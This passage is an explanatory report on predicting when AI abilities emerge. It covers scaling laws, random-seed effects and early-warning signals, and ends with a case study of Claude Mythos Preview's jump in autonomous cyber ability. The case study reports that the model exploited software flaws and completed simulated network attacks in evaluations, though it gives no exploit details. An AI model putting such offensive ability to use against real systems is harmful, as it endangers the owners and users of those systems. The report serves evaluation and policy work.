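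The method also used results from weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, working through tasks in many steps. But the prediction relied on GPT-4's own scores on the standard tests, so it could be made only after GPT-4 was trained. To forecast before training, a developer would have to predict the model's standard test scores from compute and then apply the curve to them, which would combine the errors of both forecasts. Even without that step, the method is useful to testers, who could run cheap tests on a finished model to decide which expensive ones are worth running.

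### Equal loss on the same data

If loss determined every ability, a developer would not need to choose a task. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, come closest to showing that it does, using more than 6,000 model snapshots. They trained models of about 420 million parameters, added public ones, and changed one factor at a time: the training text, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the model's design, its size or the training settings.

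For each combination, they compared the loss on general text, L₁, with the loss on the correct answers to test questions, L₂. The two followed a curve of the form

L₂ = K · (L₁ − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on each, and K and κ are constants. Changing the training text moved the curve a long way. The tokenizer and the design made little difference, even when the design was Mamba, which works quite differently from the usual transformer, and size and training settings made almost none.

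One pair of their models shows how much the text used to measure loss matters. Both were Mamba models of the same size, trained on about 8 billion tokens, one from C4 and the other from web pages selected for educational value. Their average losses on five collections of general text were nearly equal, at 3.61 and 3.63. On the correct answers to MMLU questions, the C4 model's loss was 5.04 and the other's was 2.14.

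Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on correct answers rather than the number of questions a model gets right, so their results don't establish that two models with equal loss on the same data have equal abilities. By Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, loss on correct answers can improve without a matching improvement in accuracy. The curve fitted a Mamba model well on ARC Challenge even though that model never did better than guessing. Du and colleagues' and Snell and colleagues' results on accuracy do support the conclusion that equal loss means equal abilities, though each team worked with a single type of design.

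Lourie and colleagues (2026) build their method on this link between loss and ability. They found that small models need extensive tuning before a scaling law appears. A run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million, so researchers can tune the small models thoroughly. Larger models need less tuning: 28.1% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss at 134 million parameters, compared with 7.9% at 4 million.

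Extrapolating far beyond the data remained unreliable. The laws worked across about a tenfold increase in model size, but when the researchers fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data and diverged further out, mostly because their estimates of the lowest possible loss varied so much. When the researchers compared two transformer designs, one was ahead at every size they tested. Their forecast of whether it would stay ahead in much larger models depended on whether they assumed that both designs had the same lowest possible loss.

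Lourie and colleagues want to build better models, and for that purpose it doesn't matter which abilities a lower loss will bring. They write that the link between loss and capabilities holds "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance". But someone deciding what to test for needs to know which abilities to expect.

### What each method needs in advance

Three of the four approaches work only for an ability that someone has already named and built a test for. Two of those three also need existing models that sometimes pass that test.

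| Approach | What the forecaster must already have | How far it has reached |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating pass rates (OpenAI) | A test whose problems every small model sometimes solves | 1,000 times the compute |
| Fine-tuning weaker models (Snell and colleagues) | A test and a few hundred or more solved examples; the models may still score at chance | About 4 times the compute |
| Pooling public models (Ruan and colleagues) | Weaker models scoring at least slightly above chance, and the new model's scores on standard tests | From models at or below the smallest LLaMA 2 to one with 405 billion parameters |
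| Matching loss on the same data (Mayilvahanan and colleagues) | An earlier model with the same training data and the same loss | Shown for existing models, not as a forecast |

Testers can match models by loss without specifying an ability in advance, but matching doesn't identify abilities by itself. It lets a tester apply what people have learned about an earlier model to a new one, including abilities that users found by accident. If the new model has a lower loss than any before it, the tester can still use the curve to predict its loss on a particular test, but must already have that test. None of the four methods would have led a tester to give a language model descriptions of criminal defendants, as Ganguli and colleagues did.

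### Forecasts by the calendar

Many forecasters plot the best score of any model against the date and ignore how the models were trained. The trend reflects the combined effect of better algorithms, better data and more compute, and outsiders can plot it without a company's private figures. It doesn't predict what a particular model will do, but a regulator could use it to estimate when a test will be needed.

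In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored forecasts of this kind, including his own, against 18 months of progress. In August 2025 he predicted, as part of a forecasting panel, that the best model would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had expected them to reach about that level in 2030, and most of the panel had been more cautious.

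Todd forecast that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 53% a year earlier. The research group METR rates tasks by how long they take people. Most forecasters also expected models to need until the end of 2026 to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time on this measure, but models did so in April. Todd had forecast that they would reach six hours by the end of the year, which looked about right in October.

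The general public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting political events) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast of AI companies' revenue may also prove too high.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated small gains at low scores. On the curve these tests tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects the next step to add only two more points will guess far too low.

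Progress in mathematics also surprised people in a way that no benchmark trend would have captured. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. There are seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar reward. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. He could not have learned the size of that gap even from a perfect forecast of the FrontierMath score.

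These misses come from one period of fast progress, and many of them share a cause, so there were fewer independent failures than misses. They don't prove that forecasters will always be too slow. But a regulator who had used the typical forecast of 2025 to schedule new tests would have had them ready too late.

Better statistics would help only to a limited extent, because the trend lines are based on little data. Fabricio Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, found the data inadequate for the analysis, and instead published an audit of them, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (August 2026). He selected 62 AI systems, which he does not present as a complete list. To relate compute to ability, he needed systems with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon (the length of task a model completes half the time), but only seven had both.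 All 35 systems with downloadable weights had compute estimates, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026.

The tests also change. METR revised its time-horizon test, and Costa compared the results of seven systems tested on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the slope was about 1.2, which means that a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. If a forecaster joined the two series, progress would appear to speed up at the switch even if it had not. With only seven systems, the slope could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.02 and 1.39. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would require testing 23 to 31 systems on both versions of a benchmark.

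METR's programme also supplied 52 of the 71 measurements in the audit. They are useful, but a flaw in METR's choice of tasks would affect all 52, and there is no other long-running programme to check them against.

Costa doesn't conclude that forecasting is impossible, and some of the gaps would be easy to close. Developers could publish how much compute they used, and testers could run the old and new versions of a benchmark on the same models before retiring the old one. For now, legislators setting compute thresholds have no public figures linking compute to ability for the newest closed models in Costa's sample.

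## Identical training runs with different outcomes, and the partial theories of why

Most of the forecasts so far treat an ability as a fixed result of a model's size, data and training method. But training also involves chance, because the training program gives the parameters random starting values and shuffles the text. Both depend on a random seed, a number that the developer supplies. Two runs can share a design, data and settings and differ only in their seeds. Published scaling curves rarely show the effect of the seed, because researchers usually train one model of each size.

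### Models that split into two groups

In the main experiment of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores fell into two groups. Some models had learned a method that also worked on longer numbers, others mostly failed, and few scored in between.

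Highly successful models appeared abruptly at three layers (stages of processing). With more layers, the share of successful models and their accuracy rose gradually, and success became the most common outcome only in larger models. Someone who trained one model of each size would therefore probably have overestimated the size needed for the ability.

A larger model can also be less likely to succeed at a task. Zhao and colleagues trained 250 models of each size to count, using sequences of up to 30 numbers, and tested them on sequences of 60. As they widened the models, average accuracy fell before it rose again. The successful models kept improving with width, but over part of the range fewer models succeeded.

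Hundreds of full runs would cost too much for larger models, so Zhao and colleagues imitated them with Qwen2.5, a public model family. They reset a model's last attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times and trained each resulting copy further on a mixture of news text and MMLU exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all the copies did about as well as guessing or better. Every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level at only 10%.

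Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so a score near zero means that a model failed to give answers in the required form. The split in accuracy therefore mostly reflected whether models could handle the multiple-choice format, and better prompting might have raised some of the low scores. All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the groups, though, because they also appeared when the researchers measured loss on the exam questions. The distribution of training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak, so a developer watching only that loss would have missed the split. This weakens the case for expecting models with the same data and nearly the same loss to have the same abilities.

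### How an average can create or hide a jump

Suppose that a failed run scores 0% on some test and a successful run scores 90%, and that the odds of success rise steadily with size:

| Model size | Successful runs | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| 3 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 5 | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| 6 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

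The mean score rises smoothly even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. At size 4 the mean is 54%, but no model of that size scores close to that. The most common score jumps from 0% to 90% between sizes 3 and 4, although the chance of success rises only from 40% to 60%. A chart with one run per size could show a sudden jump, a late one or a zigzag, depending on luck. In the counting experiment, the models trained with seed 93 produced a sharp jump, while those trained with seed 205 produced an almost straight line.

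A mean can also mislead when only some models change. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler wrong one. Other sentences in the training text supported one rule or the other. Once 10% of those sentences supported the correct rule, mean accuracy on a test that distinguished the rules jumped from near zero to 80%. But some models still scored 0%, and the rest scored between 80% and 100%.

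### What a few pilot runs can miss

A developer might train several cheap pilot models to see whether a planned model is likely to have some ability. If one run in five acquires it, the chance that five pilots all lack it is 0.8^5, or 33%. The developer would need 14 pilots to bring that chance below 5%. If only one run in twenty acquires the ability, five pilots will all lack it 77% of the time.

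Five failures are therefore weak evidence of a low success rate. Even if the true rate were 45%, five runs in a row would fail about one time in twenty. This calculation also applies only to models the size of the pilots. The planned model is larger and usually has better odds of gaining the ability, so an ability that the pilots lack by bad luck may be close to certain in the model that the developer releases.

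### Sudden changes in attention

Attention is the operation in a language model that sets how much each earlier token contributes to predicting the next one. A model has many attention heads, and each learns its own pattern of which earlier tokens to use.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces some sudden abilities to sparse attention patterns. The study used Pythia, a public family of models with snapshots saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. In one task, the model saw a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, which it had to supply. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, but at different points in training. Larger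 models learned it earlier on average.

In each successful run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring snapshots. Baherwani and colleagues compared the attention patterns in those two snapshots. Before the jump, two of the important heads spread their attention almost evenly. After it, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied.

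To check whether the patterns caused the jump, the researchers ran the earlier snapshot on the same text but forced its most influential heads to use the later snapshot's patterns. Changing 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The rest of the model had evidently already learned what it needed, which fits Snell and colleagues' finding that a little fine-tuning can bring out an ability early. But a tester can't use this method to forecast an ability, because the patterns have to come from a model that already has it.

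Experiments with artificial puzzles suggest why chance matters. In one puzzle, each output depended on a few positions in a row of ones and zeros, and the model had to identify those positions. Small models could learn any version with 8 positions, but with 32 they made almost no progress in 10,000 steps except on the simplest versions. A model that had failed to learn a 16-position version did so in under 1,000 steps when given a built-in bias towards the correct attention pattern. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each attention head searches separately for a useful pattern. If so, a model with more heads has more chances to find one, which would explain why larger models are more likely to succeed.

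### Skills as separate units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a theory in which the loss can fall smoothly even though every skill arrives suddenly. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, called quanta, each of which it has either learned or not. A unit might be a fact or a small procedure. Models learn the most frequently useful units first, and the usefulness of the unit with rank k follows

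p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

where p_k is the share of predictions that the unit improves. A model that has learned the first n units then has a loss of

L_n = L_∞ + c · n^(−α)

where L_∞ is the lowest possible loss and c is a constant. This has the same form as a scaling law if larger models simply have room for more units.

Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles, some of which came up far more often than others. The networks learned each puzzle suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

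Under this theory, a forecaster who knew how often a skill helps to predict the training text could work out when models will learn it. The Pythia models' losses give an α of about 0.083. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a skill that is useful a thousand times less often than another then needs a model about 590 times as large. Michaud and colleagues also tried to measure the frequencies directly. They grouped 10,000 tokens by which parts of a small model helped to predict them, and one group contained tokens that continued a number sequence. The group sizes implied an exponent of 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, instead of 1.083 (1 + α). With 1.24, the larger model would need to be only about 260 times as large.

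As set out at the start, a useful theory must predict which ability will appear, at what scale and with what training recipe, and with what margin of error. This one comes closest on scale, but only for a skill that somebody has already named and can count in the training text. Nobody knows how to count the passages that a skill such as planning a cyberattack would help a model predict. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in separate units. They found that Pythia's predictions on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of one, so each of those predictions would have to depend on many units.

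Other researchers dispute the role of frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps, and proposes alternatives, including a "domino" model. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) also mentions accounts in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. Baherwani and colleagues found that models of the same size learned to continue a numbered list at different times, although the skill was equally common in all their training text, so frequency could at best determine the average time.

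### Skills in combination

A dangerous task usually requires several skills at once. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) assume the scaling law and derive what a falling loss implies for combinations of skills. They also assume that understanding any passage requires a fixed number of skills drawn at random from a long list, and that a model's mistakes on questions about the passages closely follow its excess loss, the part above the unavoidable minimum.

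Multiplying both parameters and data by ten roughly halves the excess loss, from about 0.246 to 0.124 in the Chinchilla example. Suppose this cuts the share of passages with a mistake from 10% to 5%. If the passages are then joined two at a time, about 10% of the joined passages contain a mistake, the same share as for the smaller model's single passages. Each joined passage needs twice as many skills, which can be treated as a random collection of pairs. The calculation that guaranteed a certain competence at single skills for the smaller model therefore guarantees the same competence at pairs of skills for the larger one. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four skills, and a third extends it to groups of eight.

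With 10,000 skills, there are about 10^32 ordered groups of eight, far more than any training text could contain. By this argument, a model must become competent at most of these combinations without having seen them. A model may therefore have a dangerous combination of skills that nobody has written about.

But the theory doesn't identify the skills, so a tester can't use it to decide which combination to look for. Arora and Goyal say it also can't predict how fast abilities improve within a field such as mathematics, because the overall loss doesn't show how much of the improvement goes to each field. The guarantees are averages over text like the training data, and a model may never learn some combinations. The guarantees are also lower limits, so abilities may arrive sooner than the theory predicts.

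### Thresholds borrowed from physics

Some researchers hope to find laws for when abilities emerge, similar to the law that water freezes at a definite temperature. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, call an ability emergent only if several tasks improve sharply together and the improvement coincides with the model learning some structure in its data. They tested this with an invented language of 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. A noun could go only with properties from its own class, and the training text showed only some of the permitted pairs.

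The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which nouns go with which verbs, and soon afterwards it got better at unscrambling sentences. Much later it began to accept descriptions it had never seen paired with a given noun, apparently because it had learned the classes.

Lubana and colleagues modeled this last change with percolation theory, which describes how separate clusters join into one as links are added at random. Each noun and each property is a point, and each noun-property pair in the training text is a link. If there are E nouns and K properties, one large cluster begins to form at about √(E × K) links. For a class of 90 nouns and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs. With four times as many properties, the threshold doubles. The theory correctly predicted how the change shifted when they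 altered the number of properties.

This is a real forecast of a specific ability, and it worked because the researchers had written the language and knew its structure. Nobody has a comparable account of what there is to learn from ordinary text, and Lubana and colleagues claim only that researchers can sometimes build a predictive theory when they know the structure.

In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove conditions under which a model's overall performance settles at a definite value as its size, data and training steps all grow without limit. By their analysis, models built like GPT-2 meet these conditions, but models built like its predecessor, GPT-1, don't. The results concern a single measure of general performance, which can't separate skill at chemistry from skill at chess. Simon (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*,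 argues that a theory of how networks learn is now emerging. None of the accounts above yet lets a regulator name an ability that hasn't appeared and predict the scale at which it will, with a margin of error.

### A warning from inside a training run

An ability that appears suddenly in tests may build up gradually inside the model. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that slowly acquire useful internal features before they abruptly master a task. If testers knew which features to watch, they could anticipate a new ability during training even without a general theory.

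In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, independent author Howe (2026) tried to forecast when models would learn induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Before a model can do this, one of its attention heads usually learns to draw on the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, with identical settings and different seeds, and raised an alarm when such a head appeared. Induction followed a median of 975 steps later, about 15% of the training up to that point. The training loss was equally good for ranking the runs from earliest to latest, but its median lead was only 50 steps.

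Howe then applied the same rule, unchanged, to new models. It predicted a 300-step window in which induction would appear, and this was correct in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different language of the same kind. To check for false positives, Howe also trained ten models that could never learn induction because their text contained no repetition, and the rule did not predict induction in any of them.

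The rule failed when the task changed. In another language, the previous token also helped with ordinary predictions, so the warning head formed even when induction was impossible, and the rule raised a false alarm in all ten such runs. Howe removed the false alarms by also requiring an early, partial improvement at copying. Halving the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) more than doubled the delay between the alarm and induction, so Howe replaced the fixed number of steps with a ratio. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at about 84% of the time to induction, and the new rule was right in all five new runs.

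If the same ratio held for an ability that appeared on day 90 of a large training run, the warning would come around day 76. That would leave two weeks, which is enough to run an existing test, but the trials of GPT-4's help with biological weapons took almost a year to develop and run.

Howe limits the result to small models and to named abilities with a known precursor. Most of the abilities that worry people have no known precursor. Developers of the largest models also lack the repeated runs needed to calibrate an alarm, and they can't measure false alarms because they have no runs in which the ability failed to appear. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the underlying difficulty is that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

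### From small models to frontier models

Baherwani and colleagues studied models with fewer than a billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues studied models with up to 1.5 billion, but they reset part of a finished model, which may not produce the same variation as training it again from the start. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are far larger. Training one dozens of times to measure the effect of the seed would be prohibitively expensive, so no one has measured that effect directly.

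Luck probably matters little for abilities that are easy for a model of that size, since larger models learned each simple skill more reliably. It should also matter little for broad test scores. If a test covers 100 unrelated skills and a model has a one-in-five chance of learning each, it will usually have between 12 and 28 of them, and a second run will produce a model with a similar number of skills but a different set.

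New abilities are more likely to depend on luck, because they lie near the limit of what a model can learn. At about the size where every Pythia run could repeat a string, many runs still couldn't work out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. A harmful task may also depend on one particular skill, and an average over a hundred others doesn't show whether the model has it. A developer who retrains a model from scratch with the same recipe can't safely rely on the old model's test results, even if the two models' losses match.

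## Claude Mythos Preview and the jump in cyber ability

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned out to be well ahead of the trend in cyber ability, the ability to attack computer systems. Researchers had been testing models for this ability for years, and it was already on most lists of AI dangers. The case therefore shows what a test rule can miss even when its writers have named the right ability.

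### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published account of the model and its tests, reports that testing then showed the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help.

An exploit uses a flaw in software to make it do something it is supposed to prevent. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, until then Anthropic's best model, on a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws. Mythos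 Preview still beat the older models when Anthropic removed those two flaws.

In another test, models tried to crash open-source programs from about 7,000 starting points, and Anthropic graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten programs. Mythos Preview also caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, roughly two to three times as many as Opus 4.6. A tester who counted only these minor crashes would have seen a sizeable improvement, but no sign that the model could take complete control of a program.

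Anthropic decided against a general release. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. These organisations were meant to use it to find and fix flaws before other models of similar ability spread. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the work.

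### Two explanations for the jump

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws.

The rival explanation, an outsider's guess, is that Anthropic did train the model on cyberattacks. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Cyberattacks suit this method very well because they are hard to carry out but easy to check, and there is plenty of software to practise on. A company that already tests its models for cyber ability could turn those tests into training tasks. The main evidence for this guess is that the model improved enormously at cyber tasks, substantially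 at programming and less at most other things.

Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, and its statement contradicts the guess. But the word "explicitly" means the guess could still be partly right, since a model that practises finding and fixing bugs also learns much of what an attacker needs. The company's general measure of ability, which combines hundreds of mostly internal tests, somewhat supports its account. Progress on this measure became 1.86 to 4.3 times faster in the period leading to Mythos Preview, depending on where the analysts split the trend. Anthropic attributes this to undisclosed research advances by its staff, and warns that too few tests are hard enough to measure the model's ability precisely.

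The two explanations have different implications for prediction. If cyber ability follows from general skill, forecasters could estimate it from broad measures of programming and reasoning, much as Ruan and colleagues predicted scores on new tasks from scores on standard ones. In that case, any company that builds a model that is better at programming will also make it better at cyberattacks, whether or not it intends to, and nothing in its training plans will indicate this.

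If targeted training caused the jump, the developer would have known months ahead which ability to expect, and regulators could require developers to declare what they are training for. Outsiders would find it harder to predict new abilities, because a trend could break whenever a company chose a new target. Compute thresholds would also work less well, since a smaller model with the right training tasks might catch up. Regulators could require both the declaration and a cyber test for every highly capable model without first settling what caused the jump.

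### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Much of the argument over how large the jump was came from treating two skills as one. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software, and exploit development means turning a known weakness into a working attack. An attacker needs both, while a defender who wants to repair software mostly needs discovery. Suppose a model finds an exploitable flaw in 60% of the programs it examines but can exploit only 1% of those flaws, so it can attack 0.6% of the programs. Raising the discovery rate to 90% would increase that to only 0.9%, while raising the exploit rate to 50% instead would increase it to 30%.

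Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by a research group that tracks AI progress, examines the skills separately. For exploit development, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index. Such an index gives each model an ability θ and each test a difficulty d on the same scale. In a simple version, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

where a sets how steeply scores rise with ability. Fitting this formula to many models and tests at once makes it possible to compare models that took different tests.

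On this index, Mythos Preview reached in April a level that the trend since early 2025 would have predicted for about November, which put it about 7 months ahead (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both models were ahead of the trend, but the gap between them is less certain because the intervals overlap. Some people had thought the two were about equal, partly because they were looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

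The evidence on discovery is less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of newly published serious vulnerabilities exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, and a larger search finds more flaws even if the model is no better. The security company AISLE says that some small public models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as examples. (Recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it in a large program, depending on how much of the code the model has to search.)

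The results from curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations, are the best-known evidence against a large advance in finding vulnerabilities. Earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by the project's lead developer, reports that Mythos Preview listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which curl's security team accepted one, at low severity. The model also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with few false alarms. The developer saw no evidence that it found flaws at a more advanced level than earlier tools had, and called the excitement mainly marketing, but noted that curl was only one program.

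This comparison put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage, because the earlier tools had already found the easier flaws. Even together, Mythos Preview and those tools hadn't found everything. According to posts published with *Scrutinize our assessments*, on 15 September an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source software, reported a high-severity flaw, one of curl's worst in a long time. If the flaw was already there in May, the Mythos Preview scan missed it. *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a later scan by the service that reported 45 vulnerabilities, of which the curl team confirmed five, all of low severity. The project didn't know which model the service used, so neither result can be attributed to Mythos Preview.

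Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in developing exploits, but that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. It thinks the newer model's advantage in finding them is probably more that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. Both are useful in practice because people have to check every report.

### Tests by the British government

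The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber ability since 2023, making the tests harder as models improved. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

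These challenges test skills one at a time, so AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. It did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment.

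AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference on The Last Ones could be luck alone, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

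As with the ten-step attack, a small gain in the success rate per step can double the number of complete attacks. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at each step 96.3% of the time to finish three attempts in ten, and 98.4% of the time to finish six in ten.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to, but that the tests can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

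Like METR, AISI tracks the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, but only for cyber tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The revision raised the expected growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI can't yet tell whether they mark a new, faster trend, and says its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

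### When the tests run out of room

Part of the surprise came from benchmark saturation, in which models score so close to the maximum that a test can no longer be used to distinguish them. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public cyber test from 2024, in all ten tries at each. Anthropic no longer considers the test informative for its best models.

Under the formula behind the index, a gain in ability can barely change the score on a saturated test. When a = 1, a model whose ability is 4 points above a test's difficulty scores 98.2%, and one that is 6 points above scores 99.8%, a difference of about half a challenge out of 35. The same 2-point gain, from 1 point below the difficulty to 1 point above, raises the score from 27% to 73%.

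Tests of exploit development had more room at the top, but the public ones available in April were too easy for Mythos Preview. In the weeks that followed, academic researchers produced two harder ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, reported the model's results. The size of the jump depends greatly on the test:

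| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Available before the April announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 67% | 83% | Yes |
| The Last Ones (average steps out of 32) | 16 | 22, early version | Yes |
| Firefox exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 | Only inside Anthropic |
| ExploitGym (898 flaws) | 15 | 157 | No |
| ExploitBench (full control, 41 flaws) | 0 | 21 | No |

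Mythos Preview's score of 83% on CyberGym looks like an ordinary step forward, and a later rescoring that raised Opus 4.6 to 74% makes the step smaller still. Epoch AI suspects that the test is essentially saturated, even though 83% seems to leave room for improvement. The instructions don't make it very clear that a model must use only the flaw it was given, and the best models cause a crash at least 95% of the time when any flaw counts. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of its flaws allow the kind of exploit the test asks for, so the highest possible score is well below 100%. To judge how close a model is to the highest possible score, a tester must know how many of the tasks can be solved at all.

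AISI's tests were also close to the limit of what they could measure. Only six tasks in its tracking suite take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI allowed each model only 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with up to 100 million in the network simulations. Without that cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length for them. The cap keeps results comparable across models, but it understates what an attacker with a larger token budget could do. A test rule that sets one budget for both tracking progress and estimating what attackers could do will therefore do one of them badly.

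### What a rule from 2025 would have caught

If a legislature had passed a rule in 2025 requiring cyber tests before release, it would have chosen a sensible ability to test. Anderljung and colleagues had listed attacks on computer systems among the main dangers in 2023, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government bodies, with cyber as one of the main areas to examine. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that models already had sophisticated cyber abilities throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026.

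Choosing which models to test would also have been fairly easy, since any rule aimed at the most capable models should have covered this one. Deciding when to test, and which version, would have been harder. A rule that applied only to general releases would not have covered Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had used for six weeks before the company gave it to selected partners. AISI tested the model before that limited release, but according to Epoch AI, the partners received a stronger version than the one in AISI's first report. A rule would have had to require testers to repeat the test on the final version, or at least to check that the model had not improved since the earlier test.

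The choice of test would have mattered most. Someone drafting the rule in 2025 would probably have picked an established public test. Mythos Preview would have stayed below a strict-sounding threshold of 90% on CyberGym. It would have got a perfect score on Cybench, which would not have shown how far its ability exceeded the test. But if the rule had defined the dangerous ability as completing an attack on a small company network without human help, even the weaker version of the model would have crossed the threshold in AISI's tests.

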